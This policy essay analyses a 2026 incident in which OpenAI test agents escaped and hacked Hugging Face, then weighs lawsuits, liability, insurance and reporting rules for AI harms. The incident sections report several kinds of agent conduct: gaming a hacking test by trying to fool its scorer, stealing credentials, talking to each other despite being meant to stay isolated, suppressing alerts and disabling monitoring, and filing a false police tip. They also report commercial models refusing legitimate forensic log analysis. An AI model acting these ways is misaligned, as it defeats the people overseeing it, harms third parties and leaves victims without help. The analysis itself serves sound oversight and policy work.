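The agents' operation lasted about four and a half days counting from their first recorded action, or about two and a half counting from the first leak of internal data from a Hugging Face server. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's detailed timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. For the first two days, the agents were working on an outside machine that they used as a base. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the first leak to 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 58 hours before the agents' last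 recorded action. That fits the figure of roughly two and a half days in California's later lawsuit.

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Hugging Face's record of the agents' actions begins, on the outside machine |
| 11–13 | The agents are inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, author unknown |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
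| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI publicly identified itself ten days after its agents first got into Hugging Face, whereas Britain and the United States took more than seven months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya.

### What Hugging Face worked out alone

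Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of days. The company reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. It also concluded, correctly, that AI agents had run the attack from start to finish.

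Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had broken in or which model they used. It did not even know whether the model was open-weight or a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified no culprit.

Safety filters hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first gave the logs to leading commercial models, but the logs were full of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

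Few victims could have switched so easily. A hospital without a suitable model, or the staff and hardware to run one, might have had to wait for outside specialists while the attack became harder to trace. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions after the incident. Investigators would lose less time if AI companies approved likely victims and forensic firms for this kind of access in advance.

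### What only OpenAI could supply

OpenAI knew which models had been running, what task it had given them and what they had written while reasoning about it. A research prototype had done most of the hacking, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. No outsider could have matched the prototype to a known model, because OpenAI had never released it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also found from OpenAI's records that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which Hugging Face had attributed to a single agent system working through many short-lived environments. The 700 were among about 1,200 agents that had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep all of them isolated from one another.

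The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days in total at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand complete transcripts. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published. They report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

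Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but no evidence of when OpenAI's staff first knew about it, because OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account for that.

Motive is usually the hardest part of an attribution, but here the agents had left a written record of their reasoning. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking, because the five customer datasets they opened seemed to relate to it. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they were more interested in learning how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. On either account, the agents were cheating and had no plan to sell secrets or cause damage.

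This would have been hard to establish from outside. The agents had taken passwords and private source code, so a government that received only Hugging Face's logs could reasonably have suspected espionage. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

OpenAI discovered the intrusion at Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers, and OpenAI at first saw no connection to the intrusion. Without that attack, OpenAI might not have investigated.

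While investigating, OpenAI's staff found that agents had been storing files in an account on another company's service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because an intruder in its systems had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction based on a talk by OpenAI, describes this as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible.

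Hugging Face then reported two more matches in its evidence, the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The three matches together left little doubt. The shared credential alone could have been a coincidence, because the agents had found some of their credentials on the open internet, where others could have found them too.

### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Hugging Face would probably have come to suspect OpenAI anyway. It had the server's name and had recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine while fighting off the intrusion. The datasets the agents opened also pointed to someone running a particular hacking test on AI models, and few organisations do that with models this capable. Law enforcement could have requested records from the companies whose services the agents had passed through.

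But Hugging Face didn't name OpenAI on 16 July. Neither company has said whether Hugging Face already had the server's name in its files by then, or whether anyone there had recognised it. The name alone would be weak evidence, because an attacker who wanted to frame OpenAI could have planted it.

Much of the other evidence pointed to bystanders. The storage account and the Hugging Face accounts that the agents used belonged to users whose passwords had leaked. An investigator who traced any of these accounts would first have reached another victim. The outside machine belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. After reports that the agents had got into Modal's systems, Hugging Face clarified that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that on 30 July Hugging Face also made clear that the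 creators of the hacking test had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it.

Hugging Face corrected these points within days, when it already knew who was responsible. If it hadn't known, the bystanders might have stayed under suspicion for much longer. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would probably have come under strong suspicion within weeks or months, but firm proof would have required its internal records, which a court would have had to order it to hand over before it deleted them.

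### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the hacking test on 19 July and had blocked it completely by the next day. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the prototype. It gave a talk about the incident at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published its technical report three weeks later, on the same day as the independent investigation.

The report also describes longer-term changes. OpenAI was cutting its riskiest research off from the internet and extending its automated monitoring of what models write as they reason. If staff receive an alert and can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although OpenAI made the calculation already knowing what the monitoring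 had to catch.

OpenAI made these changes before anyone punished it. The prospect of lawsuits, embarrassment, and the agents' attacks on its own computers may all have encouraged it. The changes did not end its problems with monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed another in early October, saying that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

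### California's lawsuit

State officials acted first. In August, a group of state attorneys general demanded more information, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The statement describes the model as one OpenAI had "released", although the main model was an internal prototype.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had some authority over OpenAI's safety practices. In 2025 he approved the company's restructuring in return for binding commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a POLITICO report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI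 Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

Bonta makes two legal claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety while knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk.

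The second claim doesn't depend on how much harm Hugging Face suffered, which helps Bonta because the known damage was limited. He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the financial remedies as repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

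The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's description of the attack as one of "80 known incidents". If each incident were one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), which is trivial for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each person a company misled as a separate violation. If there were a million such people, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

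Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly. Not all of these were break-ins at other companies. Press reports don't include details on how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and some may have involved an agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have.

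Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. He says it withheld details about the full set of incidents it knew of, so the total of 80 may be too low.

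OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri pointed to the published reports and the stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. Other labs' difficulties may show that the problem is hard to solve, but they are not evidence against the charge that OpenAI withheld information. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

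### No sign of federal charges

Hugging Face reported the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. The Record noted on 21 July that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had shown no malicious intent. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini. By mid-November there was no public sign of federal charges, although METR had testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

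Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment by graduate student Robert Morris that spread out of control. A court convicted Morris even though he had not meant to cause damage.

But Morris deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's. A reader of Schneier's post thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the law wasn't written for, and that seems right on the public evidence. A person who did what the agents did could go to prison, but the law may not cover a company whose recklessness let its agents do it.

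### Deterring a company that did not notice

OpenAI didn't know about the attack, so the threat of punishment couldn't have led it to call the attack off. The threat could only have influenced earlier decisions, and OpenAI's report describes two that mattered.

On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents probing its internal network during the same hacking test. The staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another, and it accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

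Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The alerts support this, and one of OpenAI's teams had already seen agents reach the internet without permission in May. In OpenAI's favour, the agents used flaws that nobody had known about, and OpenAI had fixed the flaws it found. The evidence that OpenAI should have expected another escape is stronger than the evidence that it should have expected a large attack on another company.

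A careless company saves the time and money that a precaution would have taken. Suppose pausing the tests for a proper investigation would have cost $1 million, and managers saw a 1% chance of an escape that would harm somebody. Even if attribution and punishment were certain, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to make the pause worthwhile on financial grounds alone. If the managers thought the chance was 0.1%, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion. Punishment therefore deters carelessness poorly when a company underestimates the danger, as OpenAI seems to have done.

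The threat of punishment also has to influence the people who make the decision. The staff on duty on 27 June were probably not thinking about civil penalties, but the threat of a large one could still have given OpenAI's leaders a reason to require staff in advance to stop the test after such an alert. OpenAI is now drafting such rules. The court order that Bonta wants might do more than the fine, because a judge could order OpenAI to take specific precautions. Checking that OpenAI took them would be a form of ex ante verification.

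### Whether punishment discourages the next disclosure

A company that discovers such an incident has to decide whether to reveal it. Let *D* be what disclosure will cost it in penalties, lawsuits and reputation, *H* what it will lose if outsiders uncover the incident after it has hidden it, and *q* the probability that they do. If it cares only about these costs, it will disclose when

*D* < *q* × *H*

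If a company would lose 100 by disclosing an incident and 200 if it hid the incident and was exposed, it will disclose only if the probability of exposure is above one half. If that probability is 5%, the loss from exposure would have to be more than 2,000 for the company to disclose. Raising the penalty for every incident, reported or not, doesn't help, because it raises the loss from disclosure too. The same problem arose with states that might hide a loss of uranium to avoid punishment.

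By 20 July, OpenAI was very likely to be exposed. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, had the name of OpenAI's server, and had just learned that OpenAI had the stolen credentials. OpenAI deserves some credit for going public the next day, but its announcement is weak evidence that a company would reveal an incident nobody else had noticed. OpenAI acknowledged incidents to California's investigators that it had not published, which suggests that it often doesn't reveal such incidents, though some may have been too minor to announce.

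The lawsuit could encourage or discourage monitoring and disclosure. According to Boone, Bonta draws on OpenAI's disclosure in October about agents that could switch off monitoring, and on research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer. Companies might also monitor their agents less closely, since they can't be asked to hand over records of incidents they never detected. But Bonta is also suing over poor monitoring and misleading statements, so a company that monitored or disclosed less would still be taking a risk.

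There is little evidence yet about which effect is stronger. OpenAI published both of those findings even though Bonta had already opened his investigation. But it had not yet been sued, and one company's behaviour over two months can't show what others will do.

A court could improve the incentives by reducing penalties for companies that disclose promptly and completely, and adding a separate penalty for concealment. This would lower *D* and raise *H*, but it would do little about incidents outsiders have almost no chance of discovering. To find these incidents, regulators would need access to companies' internal records before anyone complains.

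## Lawsuits and liability for AI harm

Within a single country, liability law works much like a ban on use does for states. An AI company can build what it likes without an inspector's approval, but it has to pay for the harm that follows. The victims' lawyers attribute the harm to the company, and the damages are the penalty. Most of these lawsuits would come under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and dangerous products.

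To win a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares this to owning a tiger, where the owner is responsible for anyone the tiger hurts, regardless of precautions. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for a similar rule on the grounds that developers can't fully remove the risk that advanced AI creates for digital infrastructure.

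### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

The standard comparison of liability and regulation is economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984. The choice between them depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

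Liability has an advantage when companies understand the danger better than regulators do, because it lets each company choose its own precautions. A frontier developer, which trains the most capable models, knows far more about its unreleased models than any government does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, relies heavily on this point in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview. He doubts that Congress could write down the steps that make a model safe when the developers don't know them either. But knowing more only helps if the company draws the right conclusions, and OpenAI misjudged the alerts it received before the Hugging Face break-in.

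Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. A large developer could compensate a hospital for a week without computers, but probably not a country for a month without electricity.

Companies that escape lawsuits have less reason to be careful, because they pay only for the harm that victims successfully sue over. Weil thinks harm from AI is easier to sue over than pollution, because everyone contributes to climate change, whereas an injury from AI usually comes from one particular system. That is convincing for a faulty product with a known maker, but much less so for an attack that somebody ran with a downloaded model.

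A developer may not know what its own AI has done. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its internal agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that both incidents were months old and that Anthropic seems to have found them only recently, while reviewing its logs.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts get involved only after an accident, while regulators also have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone. This matters a great deal for driving, because there are millions of drivers, but less for frontier AI, where there are few companies to check.

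These factors favor liability for moderate harms when the responsible party can be identified, and they make regulation more important as the possible harm grows. Shavell similarly concluded that activities with serious risks to health or the environment need direct regulation. His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds a case for using both, because regulators lack the knowledge to set perfect rules, and companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay take too little care under liability alone.

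### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $500 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $0.5 billion. If a precaution costing $2 billion would remove the risk, the public would gain $8 billion overall, but the company would be $1.5 billion worse off, so it would not take the precaution if it considered only its own finances.

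Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. A larger penalty therefore adds no deterrence. If a court doubled the damages to $20 trillion, the company's expected loss would stay at $0.5 billion. The company also has no financial reason to make the disaster smaller. Cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion would save the public $9 billion in expectation, but either disaster would bankrupt the company.

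Victims could also sue the company's partners and customers. In the comments under his post *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil estimates that this would increase the maximum amount victims could collect by less than a factor of ten.

### Charging for the disaster that didn't happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making companies pay for risking an uninsurable catastrophe when they cause smaller accidents that they can still pay for. On top of compensating the victim, a company would pay punitive damages based on the catastrophe it risked.

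He gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part. Some fall ill and sue. The system has shown that it will harm people to reach its goal, and the company could not have been confident beforehand that the harm would be so limited.

Weil sets out a formula for each victim's punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With simpler symbols, it is

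*S* = *N* × (*c* / *C*) × *e*

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect damages. *c* is this victim's compensation, and *C* is the total compensation that, at release, the company should have expected to owe. *e* measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, relative to the average for all injuries the company could pay for.

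For the company in the earlier example, *N* is $10 billion. Suppose its system also had a 10% chance of injuring 500 patients in a trial, with $1 million of harm to each. *C* is then 10% of $500 million, or $50 million. If the trial goes wrong and *e* is 1, each patient gets $1 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages ($10 billion × $1 million / $50 million). The punitive damages total $100 billion. The company had a 10% chance of owing them, so its expected punitive damages are $10 billion, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

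The post suggests that courts could simplify this by setting *C* to the harm the system actually did. In this example, that is $500 million, so punitive damages would be only $10 billion and the company's expected bill would be $1 billion. The simpler method therefore deters a tenth as much as Weil intends. It gives the right result only when the smaller accident was certain to happen.

Weil also wants strict liability, because negligence is hard to prove when nobody knows how to build a safe system. In negligence cases, courts ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. They would similarly be reluctant to decide that a company should never have built a model. The third part of his plan is compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for more dangerous models.

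### Objections to Weil's proposal

Weil's scheme collects no damages if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. He replies that near misses don't need to be common, as long as companies expect that a dangerous system will probably cause a smaller accident first. If they respond by taking enough care, they may never pay punitive damages. He expects some dangerous systems to reveal that they are dangerous, for example by attempting a takeover they can't complete. But he accepts that his scheme would deter poorly if companies expected few near misses, and that governments would then need other policies.

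In this example, the company can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected punitive damages can reach $10 billion only if a near miss has at least a 2% chance of happening. If a near miss is less likely than that, the damages needed would exceed what the company is worth, and it would again be judgment-proof.

A company might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The formula protects against this because if the company halves the chance of the trial going wrong, *C* also halves and each award doubles, so the expected bill stays the same. This protection also fails once the chance falls below 2%.

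Juries would have to put a price on very remote risks. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would count as $80 quadrillion of harm. A jury that thought a system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction would set the expected harm, *N*, at $80 billion, while one that thought the chance was one in 100 million would set it at $800 million.

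Weil told AXRP that juries already put a dollar value on things like pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and that their estimates only need to be roughly right on average. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula based on a checklist of danger signs. Weil considers that formula arbitrary but thinks a better one could help.

If some awards exceed what a company can pay, it will pay too little on average even when the average award is correct. Suppose the correct award is $500 billion, which is also the most the company can pay, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $1 trillion. The average award is $500 billion, but the company would pay either nothing or $500 billion, an average of $250 billion.

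Victims must also prove that the company's system caused their injury. Several companies may share responsibility, with one training the original model, another adapting it and a third selling the result. Weil points out that in most American states, a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the liable companies, which can then recover part of it from the others. This helps only if the victim knows which model was involved, and a hospital can't learn that from logs that show only the commands an attacker typed. One reader of Weil's post objected that ordinary people can't afford the legal work needed to get evidence out of a company's files.

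American law is another obstacle. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The patients in the example would receive 200 times their compensation. Weil thinks courts could adopt strict liability for AI without departing far from existing law, though he doesn't expect them to do so by default. He expects his version of punitive damages to require legislation.

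The AI governance researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until governments can regulate frontier AI properly. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) disagrees, arguing that liability directly addresses the problem that developers don't bear the full cost of the risks they create. Weil's argument is strongest for harms that a company can pay for. For larger harms, his scheme depends on near misses that may not happen and on legal changes he considers difficult.

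### Insurance as a substitute for wealth

Some developers may not believe that their models are dangerous, so the threat of damages won't worry them. Compulsory insurance would require them to convince an insurer, who would be more cautious. Weil suggests that a regulator could decide how much cover a model needs instead of approving or rejecting it. Under this scheme, the developer could release the model if an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford.

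The insurer would probably want to examine the model before setting that price. Weil's plan would therefore bring back a form of verification before the fact, done by insurers. If no insurer would offer a policy, the requirement would work as a ban.

Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies pay about $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, but only 0.1% of a $10 trillion disaster. He would treat harms above that limit as uninsurable and address them through punitive damages, and he would raise the limit for any company that showed it had found more insurance.

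Insurers have been reducing their exposure to AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can cope with one large claim, but they worry more about a fault in a widely used model causing thousands of claims at once, because premiums from unaffected customers couldn't offset those losses.

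The exclusion is optional, and specialist insurers sell some AI cover. But a business whose policy excludes AI has to pay for any harm itself, so it becomes judgment-proof sooner.

Strict liability could make this worse. Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could raise the cost of insuring against injury and so hurt the people it is meant to protect. Kahn adds that it might discourage companies from releasing open models. That would hurt legitimate users, but it would also leave attackers with fewer models they could run without anyone keeping records.

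### What happened in other industries

The best evidence for compulsory insurance comes from a study of leaks from underground fuel tanks in the United States, *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), by Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White. One state stopped paying for clean-ups from a public fund, so tank owners had to rely on private insurers. The insurers gave owners financial reasons to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. Leaks fell by more than 20%, which meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

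In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to post a bond to cover environmental costs. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. Most were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records. Problems such as groundwater contamination then fell sharply. This is fairly direct evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects how companies behave and that a financial requirement can reduce it.

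Both industries had accidents often enough for insurers to estimate the odds. Nobody has comparable records for AI disasters, so insurers would find it much harder to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one.

The evidence on liability without such requirements is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2003 that American laws limiting drivers' liability for accidents increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that insurance led to more deaths, presumably because insured drivers took less care. Under Weil's plan, a developer with a fixed premium might likewise become less careful after buying its policy.

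Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) reached a less favourable conclusion about liability. It associated state laws that mostly limited lawsuits with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, excluding traffic accidents, possibly because lower legal costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper. The states that passed these laws may also have differed in other ways, so the estimate is less certain than one from a controlled experiment.

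Companies can also reorganise to avoid paying. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that businesses' attempts to escape liability for long-term hazards had increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could limit its liability by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company pay or required the subsidiary to carry insurance.

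### European rules from 9 December 2026

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The directive covers products that first go on sale or into use after 8 December 2026.

The directive makes several things easier for victims:

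- If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.
- A company remains fully liable to the victim even if someone else, such as a hacker, also contributed to the harm.
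- A company that can still update its software may be liable for failing to provide a necessary security update.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. If a defective AI product shut down a hospital's equipment, an injured patient could claim, but the hospital could not, either for its servers or for lost income. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it doesn't cover money an AI agent loses while acting for a customer. Victims can still rely on other national laws in these cases.

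A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be important for AI models that even their developers don't fully understand. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives away a model as part of its business may not qualify, because the directive counts that as commercial activity.

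Each EU country has to put the directive into its own law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austrians with a claim may therefore have to wait for the easier rules.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI liability directive, which would have helped people who had to prove that a company was at fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover the testing and development of AI as well as finished products, which would address cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened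 during a test. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

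These penalties are small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The risk of a $1 million fine would do little to persuade a company to submit an honest report that could lead to a $100 million lawsuit.

SB 53 also leaves out many incidents. As passed, it covers a loss of control over a model if someone dies or is physically injured. Without an injury, it may still cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is therefore unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would have counted. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

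Neither law gives victims a new right to sue. California also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a victim may never see the report that could help prove a case.

The federal government became stricter after Anthropic's disclosures in October. The White House ordered frontier companies to immediately disclose any known incidents in which their AI had gone out of control, and to help the affected organisations repair the damage. Kahn describes this as the closest the Trump administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies. Like the state laws, the order can't reveal incidents that the company has missed.

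### Congress and state law

Supporters of federal pre-emption want national law to replace the states' AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

Congress returned to the idea in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

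*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Depending on its wording, a duty of care could give victims a clearer basis for a negligence claim, while the power to block models would let the government act before any harm occurred.

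In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published certain information about their models. A House Democrat's October 2026 draft would instead make it easier for victims to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The wording of any pre-emption law would determine how much liability survived. A ban on state laws that target AI development would probably suspend much of SB 53 and could stop a state from adopting Weil's punitive damages by statute. Negligence claims might continue, because ordinary tort law applies to everyone. California's case against OpenAI might also continue, because it relies on general rules about unfair competition and public nuisance. Weil wants any federal AI law to include a savings clause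 stating that such lawsuits can go ahead.

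## Who makes the finding, and what proof is enough

A court in San Francisco can order OpenAI to appear, hand over records and pay, but no court can do the same to a government that refuses to take part. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority. The Security Council can bind every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. According to Chatham House (2026), the Council has never passed a resolution specifically about cyberattacks. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed an American draft on North Korean sanctions that described the Lazarus hackers' work in detail.

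A finding on AI misuse would therefore usually come from the victim's own government, which would have to persuade everyone else. International law determines what that government must prove and how it may respond.

### When a hacker's act counts as the state's

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), most of which lawyers regard as binding on all states. A state is responsible for an act that breaks one of its international obligations and is legally its own. The acts that count as its own include those of:

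- its organs, such as an army unit, even when they exceed their orders;
- companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority;
- private people acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control;
- private people whose conduct it later adopts as its own.

Most disputes concern the word "control". In 1986 the ICJ ruled on American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, trained and equipped them, but the court required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the rebels broke the law. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains that effective control means control of an operation from start to finish, including the power to make it fail.

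In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test, "overall control". A state meets it by helping to plan and supervise a group's operations in general, but not just by paying for and equipping the group. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, quotes the tribunal's view that a high threshold isn't needed in every case. But the tribunal designed its test for organised armed groups, and many hackers don't belong to one. Chen and colleagues, two Chinese and two European lawyers, agree that effective control is still the majority view. Neither test covers a state that merely gives hackers money, tools or shelter.

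### One agent and three countries

Suppose a company in country A publishes an open-weight model. A contractor in country B builds an agent on it, and the agent wipes the patient records of a hospital in country C.

Country A is almost certainly not responsible, because the developer is a private company and A's government gave no instructions. The rule against helping another state break the law applies only if A's government itself gave the help and knew what it was for.

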